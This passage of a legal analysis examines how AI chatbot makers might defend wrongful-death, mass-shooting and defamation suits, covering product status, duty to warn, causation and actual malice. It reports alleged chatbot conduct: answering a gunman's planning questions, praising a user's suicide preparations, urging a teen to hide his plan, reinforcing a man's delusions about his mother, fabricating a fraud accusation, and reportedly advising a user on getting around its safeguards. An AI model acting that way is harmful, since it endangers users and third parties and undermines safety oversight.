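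Her reasoning could help OpenAI, since ChatGPT writes a new reply for each user, who may want a recipe, a legal letter or someone to talk to. Plaintiffs can answer that the same model serves everyone. They can also cite Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who manages the parallel federal cases. In November 2023, she examined the platforms feature by feature rather than taking an all-or-nothing approach. She allowed product claims over some features, including parental controls and age checks, which have counterparts in physical products. Neither ruling binds Judge Schulman in the ChatGPT cases.

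The complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the suit over the Florida State University shooting, argues that OpenAI's own website calls ChatGPT a "product." Kuhl gave no weight to a similar argument about social media, because the legal definition doesn't depend on the words a company uses. The complaint also stresses that all copies of ChatGPT are uniform. This point answers Kuhl's concern more directly, but it is in tension with the allegation that ChatGPT befriended the accused gunman and remembered details about him.

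Even if OpenAI wins this argument, it could still lose at trial. K.G.M. won her $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube on negligence claims, after Kuhl had already dismissed the product claims.

### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union has settled much of this question by legislation. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, which includes AI systems according to the preamble. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can bring them under the new rules.

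An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Damage includes medically recognized harm to mental health. If the company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. Companies can't limit this liability by contract, so a $100 cap like the one in OpenAI's terms wouldn't apply to these claims.

The directive may not cover everything a chatbot writes, because its preamble also says that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a woman injured her foot after following a newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on it for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held, under the 1985 directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot maker could compare its model's advice to the column. A plaintiff could reply that the defect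 lies in the software that composed the advice. Courts will have to decide which argument is better.

In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, the Senate bill that would restrict waivers, would also classify AI systems as products.

### What ChatGPT allegedly told the gunman

Denying a duty is most useful to a company when the victim never used its chatbot. Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of two people killed at Florida State University on April 17, 2025. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student, who pleaded not guilty (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). A survivor filed a separate federal suit against OpenAI in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

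According to *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, Ikner talked with ChatGPT for months about his loneliness, bullying, suicide, terrorism and earlier school shootings. ChatGPT identified guns in photos he uploaded and explained how to operate them. When he asked how many victims a school shooting needed to attract national coverage, it gave an estimate. He also asked when the student union was busiest, and it named weekday lunchtimes. On the day of the attack, which began at 11:57 a.m., he asked what would happen after a shooting at the university and what would happen to the shooter.

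Joshi alleges that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" and should have referred the conversations to a human reviewer. This supports her claim that the product was defective, but it also helps OpenAI's defense. The company argues in its motion to dismiss that it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage illegal activity, Martin reported.

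Elizabeth Nolan Brown, in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, defends the company on similar grounds. She argues that people ask about guns, crowds and past shootings for many harmless reasons, and that Ikner may have spread his questions over separate sessions that ChatGPT could not connect. The complaint partly answers this last point by alleging that, days before the shooting, ChatGPT recalled that Ikner had recently become a Christian. If ChatGPT could carry that detail between conversations, OpenAI may have been able to build a system that connected the warning signs too, though such a system might still not recognize a plan that the user never stated.

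### Duties to control other people

American law generally imposes no duty to control another person or to warn a potential victim. Someone who overhears a murder plot in a bar and tells no one usually owes the victim's family nothing. This rule covers failures to act, but people whose own conduct increases a danger owe ordinary care, so the radio station in *Weirum* had to pay for the crash its contest caused.

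Joshi's suit therefore depends partly on whether the judge reads it as being about what ChatGPT did or what OpenAI failed to do. If ChatGPT's answers made the attack easier or deadlier, she can rely on *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), in which the Florida Supreme Court recognized a duty of care whenever someone's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. OpenAI can reply that a search engine would have supplied the same facts, so ChatGPT added little to the danger. If the complaint is only that OpenAI didn't call the police, Joshi needs an exception to the general rule.

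The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university clinic in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient can create a duty to protect the patient's intended victim if the therapist recognized the danger or, by the standards of the profession, should have.

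California later narrowed the exception. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a teenager had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighborhood, and killed one within a day of his release from county custody. The state's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn, partly because he had named no particular victim. A 1985 statute limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Florida law is even less favorable to Joshi, because an appeals court there refused to adopt *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). Her argument that ChatGPT contributed to the danger is probably stronger than any based on a duty to warn.

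### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI can't plead ignorance as easily in the suits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning," according to one of the suits (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

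OpenAI confirmed the ban after the shooting. Some members of its safety team had urged it to tell the police, but it did not, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for reporting. The plaintiffs allege that its investigators had found a credible threat to real people, and that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. According to Bond, OpenAI denies that Lehane took part in the decision or that public relations influenced it. Sam Altman has apologized to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Newsday).

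By November, OpenAI faced 41 suits in federal court in California, including claims by the provincial government and the school district. On November 18 it asked the judge to dismiss them all, citing the First Amendment and denying any duty to warn the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on the duty from *Tarasoff*, arguing that ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

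The lack of a license may not be decisive, because the *Tarasoff* court based the duty on the relationship with the patient. But California courts have been reluctant to impose therapists' duties on people who aren't therapists. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could also argue that, as in *Thompson*, the user had named no particular victim. Her chat logs may show whether she did. OpenAI tried and failed to keep them secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

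The logs could also help the plaintiffs avoid the general rule altogether. Mother Jones reported, according to Global News, that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards. If that is true, the plaintiffs can complain about something the product did as well as the call OpenAI didn't make.

The California stalking suit over an account that OpenAI allegedly restored is closer to *Tarasoff* on whether the victims were identifiable. The plaintiff says OpenAI had flagged her alleged stalker for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity but failed to warn anyone named in his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

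OpenAI has also tried to move the Tumbler Ridge cases to British Columbia. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company argued in September that the cases belong there, where the witnesses and records are. The individual plaintiffs say that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. According to McIntyre, they also say that the province's wrongful death rules could leave some families with little more than funeral costs. If they are right, moving the cases would greatly reduce what OpenAI might pay for a death, whether or not it had been careful.

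### When knowledge creates liability

In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI's reviewers allegedly read the user's conversations and recognized the danger, while in *Joshi* nobody at the company is said to have looked. The comparison suggests that if courts hold companies liable only for threats they know about, OpenAI would have been safer from liability in both cases without a review team.

Suppose that users of the invented company's chatbot commit five attacks a year, each causing a $5 million loss. A review team costing $3 million would identify four of the attackers in advance. It would report two to the police, who would stop them, but would not report the other two because it judged them to be below its threshold. Suppose also that juries, knowing how these cases ended, always hold the company liable for failing to report an attacker it knew about and, if the law allows, one it should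 have found.

| The company is liable for | Yearly cost without a review team | Yearly cost with one | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats it knew about | $0 | $3 million + $10 million = $13 million | No review |
| Threats it knew about or should have found | $20 million | $3 million + $10 million = $13 million | Review |

The team prevents $10 million of harm for $3 million, but under the first rule the company would save money by disbanding it. The second rule corrects this by making the company pay for threats that a reasonable review would have found.

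Courts already apply a "should have known" standard to many product risks. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), brought by an insulation worker with asbestosis, a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. That included a duty to test their products, so a maker could not escape liability by declining to study the danger. The new EU directive goes further, generally letting a company escape liability by claiming that a defect was undiscoverable only if the scientific knowledge of the time would not have revealed it, whatever the company knew.

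The standard is hard to enforce because a plaintiff has to prove what proper research would have shown, and that proof may not exist if nobody did the research. Independent studies, like the Oxford test of how models respond to gradual signs of distress, can supply some of the evidence, but outsiders can't see most conversations. California's statute on therapists adds a further difficulty in cases involving threats against third parties. It protects therapists from liability if they should have recognized a danger but never received an explicit threat. If courts applied that limit to chatbots, companies would have less reason to look for threats that only monitoring could reveal.

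Internal research can also become evidence. In 2018, Snap surveyed its users about "streaks," a feature that counts consecutive days of messages between friends. More than a third called keeping a streak extremely or very important, and some described the stress as intolerable. The plaintiffs in the addiction litigation cited the survey in their complaint. A lawyer who read the complaint might reasonably advise another company not to ask its users such questions.

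Treating a chatbot as a product weakens the company's incentive to avoid safety research, because a plaintiff can prove a design defect without showing what the company knew. That knowledge can still affect punitive damages. California law also gives companies a reason to do the research. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which would be hard without studies of its own.

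A company's promises can also create a duty. Bond reported that after victims' families filed the first Tumbler Ridge suits in April, OpenAI wrote that it notifies law enforcement when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." People who volunteer to protect others can be liable for doing so carelessly, usually if they increased the danger or someone relied on them. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend a vaguer policy, which would tell users and the police less about what to expect.

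### Using later improvements as evidence

Companies might worry that fixing a product after an injury will look like an admission. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 is meant to reduce this worry by barring plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect. Plaintiffs can still use the measure for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this. Courts generally apply the rule to the fix but not to the investigation behind it, so an internal report can still reach the jury.

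California's rule against using later fixes as evidence is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the plaintiff blamed a crash on an aluminum gearbox, and the manufacturer had later switched to a stronger metal. The state's Supreme Court held that the rule did not apply to strict liability claims. It reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to deprive one plaintiff of evidence.

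In *Raine*, a state court case, the family could therefore cite the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 to support their strict liability claims, but not to prove negligence. The Tumbler Ridge cases are in federal court, where the federal rule would exclude later changes for both purposes.

The court's reasoning in *Ault* seems sound for a company that expects to pay for future injuries. The hypothetical company would lose $50 million for every year it delayed its safeguard, so delay would make financial sense only if the fix increased its liability in pending cases by more than that. The argument is weaker when few victims sue or another defense usually succeeds, because future injuries then cost the company less.

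### Detecting threats in private conversations

The main objection to a duty to detect threats is that it would require companies to watch everyone. Brown predicts that AI companies would report anyone who asked about guns, mental health or historical violence. The police would waste time on useless reports, innocent people would face dangerous encounters with officers, and users would move to foreign chatbots whose makers ignore American requests.

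The numbers support part of this. Suppose one in every 10 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or 90 people, is planning an attack. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would produce 81 correct alerts and about 900,000 false ones each week, so only about one alert in 11,000 would be real. If each alert took five minutes to check, OpenAI would need nearly 1,900 full-time reviewers, who would read the private conversations of about 900,000 innocent people every week.

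Some evidence also suggests that a duty to warn can backfire. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* feared that it would discourage dangerous patients from confiding in therapists. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%. The effect is surprisingly large, given how few killers are likely to be in therapy, and one study of state laws can't rule out other explanations. But a duty to warn might similarly discourage people who confide in a chatbot because they are afraid to tell anyone else.

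The objection is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI was already scanning conversations and people had allegedly reviewed the one at issue. Requiring a company to report a threat that its own trained investigators consider credible would involve no additional surveillance. But a duty limited to those cases would again reward companies for not employing investigators. Bond reports that Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, argues that the government should require companies to report violent threats. A statute could also specify how much monitoring a company must do, so that it couldn't avoid the duty by not looking for threats.

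Many precautions don't require a person to read users' messages. A model can refuse to continue a conversation that has turned toward planning violence, using only the messages it already processes to reply. According to Newsday, the suit on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old shot at the school, seeks a court order barring people from ChatGPT after OpenAI deactivates their accounts for violent misuse. Such an order would address the second account without a report to the police, though OpenAI might have to verify users' identities to comply.

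## Denying that the chatbot caused the harm

A company can be careless, or sell a defective product, and still owe nothing if its failure did not cause the injury. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence and wrongful death claims against OpenAI to depend on causation. Defense lawyers at Arnold & Porter likewise advise companies in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) that many cases will survive early motions and then depend on expert testimony about individual users.

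### Factual and legal causation

An act is a factual cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. It is also a legal cause if the link is close enough to justify making the defendant pay. If a driver hits a pedestrian and lightning then strikes the ambulance, the driver is a factual cause of the lightning injuries, since the pedestrian would otherwise have been elsewhere, but few courts would make the driver pay for them.

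California's test for factual causation comes from *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old who drowned on a trip to a lake with another family. The jury found the adults negligent but, after a confusing instruction on "proximate cause," decided that their negligence had not caused the death. The state's Supreme Court ordered trial judges to ask juries instead whether the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. A substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, and conduct usually fails the test if the same harm would have happened without it.

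A court should usually compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had taken the missing precaution. For example, a family that sues because the chatbot didn't end the conversation has to show that ending it would probably have saved the user. The company can reply that he would have opened another chatbot. A plaintiff who sues over a missing warning has to prove that someone would have acted on it, such as a parent if the user was a child.

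A user's earlier illness does not by itself defeat the claim. Under a long-standing rule, defendants are liable for the full harm they cause, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. A careless driver, for example, pays for all the injuries the crash causes a pedestrian with brittle bones. The illness matters if it would have led to the same death at about the same time even without the chatbot.

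### When suicide breaks the link

A superseding cause is a later act that the law treats as breaking the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. American courts traditionally treated suicide as one. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision became mentally ill and killed himself about eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act, not the railroad's negligence, was the proximate cause of his death.

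Courts have since made exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that someone who intentionally causes serious distress can be liable if the distress is a substantial factor in a suicide. A negligent defendant could be liable only if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to die. Hospitals and jails can also be liable for failing to protect people in their care from suicide.

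The exception for uncontrollable impulses may fit the case of a user with delusions better than that of one who planned his death over months. Plaintiffs in cases of planned suicide therefore have reason to allege that the company acted intentionally. Zane Shamblin's parents, for instance, claim that OpenAI deliberately aided their son's suicide through ChatGPT's design. According to McGuireWoods, they allege that the chatbot praised his preparations and repeatedly asked whether he was "ready" during a four-hour exchange just before he died.

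Plaintiffs can also answer the suicide rule more generally by arguing that omitting a precaution against suicide is careless because a suicide might follow, so it makes little sense for the suicide to excuse the omission. Many modern courts reason this way and ask whether the death was foreseeable. No appeals court appears to have decided how the suicide rule applies to a chatbot.

Courts treat crimes by third parties similarly. A hotel that leaves a guest's lock broken can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the lock was meant to prevent burglary, but an unforeseeable crime usually breaks the causal link. In the federal litigation over social media, the judge let most of the school districts' negligence claims continue but removed theories that relied on unforeseeable acts by third parties, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *MDL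 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*. OpenAI's claim that it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned therefore helps it on causation as well as duty.

### The dispute over Adam Raine's death

OpenAI argues that Adam's "full" chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI says he told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he trusted had ignored his repeated requests for help. OpenAI says he also reported increasing his dose of a medication that carries a warning about suicidal thoughts in young people. In its defense, the company also says that ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times.

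Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts show that he was at risk, but they are weak evidence that he would have died in April 2025 anyway. In a 2023 government survey, about 20% of American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Roughly 10 in 100,000 older teenagers die by suicide each year. Even if all of those deaths were among teenagers who had considered suicide, about 1,999 in 2,000 of that group would survive the year. A change of medication is a more specific alternative explanation because it could account for the timing of his death, and the family will probably need a psychiatrist to rebut it.

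The referrals are consistent with both sides' accounts. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and gave the example of a chatbot that first points to a hotline but later gives an answer that violates the safeguards, Information Age reported. The Washington Post analyzed Adam's account data and counted 74 warnings against suicide and 243 mentions of one method, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. Fortune reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times. These totals can't show whether the chatbot caused the harm, because a mention may be part of a warning, and one reply at a critical moment may matter more than 100 others.

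In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to. If it had encouraged him to let his family see the evidence, his parents might have had a chance to intervene. The allegation also weakens OpenAI's argument about people who ignored Adam, because it suggests that he was still hoping for help.

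The Raines also base a causal argument on timing. They allege that on February 12, 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations." They say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

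This before-and-after comparison is suggestive, but Adam's condition may have been getting worse for other reasons, which would also have led him to use ChatGPT more. And if the tenfold increase is in the number of messages, his overall use grew by about as much, so the share about self-harm may not have changed. A better test would compare many distressed users before and after February 12. If their use and self-harm messages also jumped, the policy change would be a more likely explanation. Only OpenAI has the data to run this test.

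Edelson, the family's lawyer, says OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else," but under California's test, the Raines don't have to prove that everyone else was blameless. OpenAI also pleads that Adam's misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part," as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, so a jury could accept that claim and still find that ChatGPT contributed.

### Words as a cause of death

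A court can find that words caused a suicide even when the person was already suicidal, as in the Massachusetts manslaughter case *Commonwealth v. Carter*. Conrad Roy, 18, had attempted suicide before. Michelle Carter, his 17-year-old girlfriend, at first urged him to get treatment but later pressed him to go through with his plan. On the night he died in 2014, he became frightened and got out of his truck. She told him by phone to get back in, as she later admitted in a text to a friend.

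The trial judge reasoned that Roy had interrupted his own plan by leaving the truck, and that Carter's instruction then caused him to resume it. He did not find that Carter's weeks of encouraging messages had caused the death. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. Neither Roy's history nor Carter's earlier efforts to get him help broke the causal link. Those efforts resemble the referrals OpenAI cites.

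Families will therefore search the chat logs for a similar moment, when the user hesitated and the chatbot urged him on. The logs may be better evidence than the prosecutors had in *Carter*, because they preserve the exact words and times. But families don't need such a moment to win, since they only have to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the harm, while the prosecutors had to prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt.

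### One set of conversations, two deaths

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on August 5, 2025. He had talked with GPT-4o for hundreds of hours over several months, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in state court in December 2025. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court later that month.

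Both estates allege that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's paranoia and convinced him that his mother was a threat. Lyons says the chatbot told him that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. Her law firm, Hagens Berman, acknowledges that his mental health had been declining since 2018 and that he had shown signs of alcohol abuse and "suicidal actions."

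The bank has to show that the chatbot's replies were a substantial factor in the killing. Its argument is fairly direct, because a man who believes that his mother is trying to kill him has a motive to attack her. OpenAI can answer that he was already paranoid and would have suspected her without ChatGPT. It can also argue that his crime was a superseding cause, so the bank will need to show that violence against someone at the center of a user's delusions was foreseeable.

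Lyons has to explain a different act, Soelberg's suicide. Believing that his mother was dangerous gave Soelberg no obvious reason to kill himself once she was dead. Lyons could argue that the delusions drove Soelberg to suicide, or that ChatGPT led him to kill his mother and the killing led him to suicide. Soelberg's earlier suicidal actions give OpenAI a stronger alternative explanation here than in the bank's case. However, if a jury finds that ChatGPT deepened a psychosis that left Soelberg unable to control his actions, the *Tate* exception could help Lyons overcome the suicide rule.

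In March 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because of the bank's suit. Seeborg refused on April 13. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused the son's suicide. He added that OpenAI might have known about the risk of one kind of violence but not the other, which matters for the failure-to-warn claims.

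Hagens Berman describes this ruling as a denial of OpenAI's motion to dismiss, but the motion did not test whether ChatGPT caused either death. The firm's case page now lists William Orrick as the judge, so Seeborg may not rule on the remaining defenses. As of early December 2026, neither the federal nor the state court appears to have ruled on causation.

The two juries could reach different conclusions without contradicting each other. If OpenAI loses one case, the other estate may try to use the verdict against the company, but that usually works only if both cases raise the same issue. Seeborg's distinction between the two deaths would make it harder to show that they do. A win for OpenAI would not normally bind an estate that took no part in the first trial.

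### What studies of chatbots have measured

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These estimates don't measure how many of those users ChatGPT endangered. Among 900 million users, 0.07% is about 630,000 people, many of whom would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot.

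Deaths among users are just as hard to interpret. The plaintiffs' memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cites 67.7 million weekly American users in August 2025. At the national rate of about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, around 9,500 of those users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have talked to it about their plans.

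Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated the questions by risk. McBain told the Associated Press he was "relatively pleasantly surprised" that the chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest questions, Fortune reported. But at the next level of risk, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

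*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which a user became increasingly delusional over 12 messages. The models tended to go along with the delusions, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never suggested help or otherwise intervened. These experiments can help prove that a design was defective, but they don't measure what happens to people who read the replies.

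Studies of real users have different weaknesses. Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but every group used a chatbot, so the study couldn't compare users with non-users. Olsen and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, including some with worsening delusions. That count misses patients who never mentioned a chatbot to their doctors, and it can't show how the 38 would have fared without using a chatbot.

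Chatbots may also prevent some suicides. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Those reports come from people who chose to keep using the app, so they are no stronger evidence than the reports of harm. But if a chatbot saves some users and contributes to the deaths of others, a study could find no average effect even though a particular family's claim was true.

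### From a risk to a single death

Even an excellent population study would rarely settle an individual case. Suppose researchers established that a chatbot increased the risk of suicide among distressed users by 50%. Of every 15 suicides among those users, 10 would have happened anyway and the chatbot would have caused five. With no other evidence, the chance that it caused any particular suicide is one in three. In general, if R is the risk with the chatbot divided by the risk without it, the chance is (R − 1) / R, which exceeds 50% only if the chatbot more than doubles the risk.

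Some courts have applied this threshold to drugs. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling against families who blamed a morning sickness drug for birth defects, partly because their experts couldn't show that it had more than doubled the risk. Chatbot plaintiffs have an advantage over those families because a drug leaves no record of how it affected a patient. A log that shows a user adopting a chatbot's suggestion, or dropping a plan to tell his mother, can raise the probability that the chatbot caused the harm well above the average for the group. Experts still have to interpret the log, and Arnold & Porter's lawyers expect companies to challenge them.

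An all-or-nothing threshold can also distort incentives. Suppose 30 distressed users of the hypothetical company's chatbot die each year, the chatbot causes 10 of the deaths, and nobody can tell which. Each family can show only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused the death, so every family loses and the company pays nothing for $50 million of harm. If the chatbot caused 20 of the 30 deaths, every family would win, and the company would pay $150 million for $100 million of harm.

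In *Uncertainty over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1985), Shavell showed that courts could correct this by awarding damages in proportion to the probability of causation. In the first example, each of the 30 families would receive a third of its loss, and the company would pay the correct total of $50 million. But 20 of those families would receive money for deaths the chatbot didn't cause, and the other 10 would get too little. American courts rarely award damages this way.

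### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm." A chatbot's maker therefore can't blame an unexpected reply on the chatbot as if it were an independent person. The statute expressly allows other evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so it doesn't bar OpenAI's arguments about Adam's history and conduct.

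The ban on arguing that a model acted on its own may be narrower than it sounds, because a company can still argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the behavior. Both arguments may rest on the same facts, but a company that makes the second one can expect questions about how much testing it did. If autonomy alone were a defense, a company could benefit from building a model that it couldn't predict or control.

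It is also unclear whether the statute applies to conduct from before it took effect. Adam Raine and Suzanne Adams both died before then, and California courts generally presume that new laws don't change the legal consequences of earlier conduct.

### Causation rules and the value of a safeguard

Requiring proof of causation does not normally weaken the incentive for safety. Suppose that, besides the 20 people its chatbot injures, the hypothetical company has 30 users a year who suffer equally serious injuries for unrelated reasons. Making the company pay for those injuries too would add $150 million to its costs whether or not it adopted the $10 million safeguard. It would have no more reason to adopt the safeguard, but it would have a strong reason to turn away anyone who seemed unwell.

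A blanket rule against liability for suicide is different because it excludes harm that the safeguard would prevent. If 11 of the 12 injuries the safeguard prevents each year are suicides, the rule cuts the liability that the safeguard saves the company from $60 million to $5 million, and the company is better off without the safeguard. The company would still have to pay a user who survived a delusion and lost his job, but not the family of one who killed himself. It would therefore have the least reason to protect users at risk of suicide, who are in the most danger.

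Supporters of the traditional rule can reply that it respects an adult's responsibility for his own decisions and that, without it, people would avoid anyone suicidal for fear of a lawsuit. A chatbot maker with that fear might make its chatbot end every conversation about despair. A rule based on foreseeability partly addresses this concern, because the family must still prove that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution that would probably have prevented the death.

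None of these rules helps a family that can't see the conversations. The Raines found Adam's chats on his devices. First County Bank had the excerpts that Soelberg had posted on social media. The Associated Press reported that those excerpts contain no discussion of killing himself or his mother. The bank alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the rest. A court can order a company to produce its logs during discovery, but a family may need some of them earlier to write a complaint that isn't dismissed before then.

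A company that deleted its chat logs quickly could reduce its liability without making anyone safer. If few families could prove causation without the logs, the company would have less reason to add safeguards, just as it would if arbitration discouraged families from suing. Courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but routine deletion before then is usually lawful, and it protects users' privacy.

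A California precedent could reduce this advantage. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and lacked the required warning sign, and nobody saw how it happened. Because a lifeguard could have witnessed the drownings as well as attempted a rescue, the California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. A court could similarly shift the burden to a chatbot maker that lacked a monitoring system a careful company would have had. This would give companies a reason to monitor, since not monitoring would make a causation defense harder to win, but it might also lead them to keep more of their users' most private conversations.

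## Defenses against defamation claims

A chatbot can also harm people who have never used it, by telling others false things about them. In March 2023, the law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT about a public figure. It told him that the person had pleaded guilty to wire fraud and invented a Reuters quotation to support the claim, according to Columbia Journalism Review. By June 2026, Volokh had counted nine American lawsuits over AI output (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

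These plaintiffs sue for defamation, which covers false statements of fact that damage a person's reputation. The First Amendment does not protect defamation outright, but the Supreme Court has used it to make these claims hard to win. Companies therefore have defenses here that they lack in a suit over a suicide.

### The elements and the level of fault

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court listed five elements of defamation. The statement must be of a kind that damages a reputation, the defendant must have communicated it to a third party, it must refer to the plaintiff, the third party must be able to understand its damaging meaning, and the plaintiff must suffer an injury. Lawyers call communication to a third party "publication," and a single reader is enough. The statement must also be false, and the defendant must have been at fault.

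How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* and later cases, a public figure must show "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not." Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, with or without spite.

Private people have less to prove. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court let states require them to show only negligence, reasoning that private people have fewer ways to answer a false story and have not sought public attention. But if the statement concerns a public matter, even a private person must prove actual malice to win punitive damages, or presumed damages, which a jury can award without proof of loss.

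### Actual malice without an author

The Supreme Court developed the actual malice standard for human publishers. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a publisher is reckless if it seriously doubted a story and printed it anyway. A plaintiff suing a newspaper can look for evidence of those doubts in a reporter's notes and emails. Adams explained that if the defendant is an organization, the plaintiff has to prove this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication.

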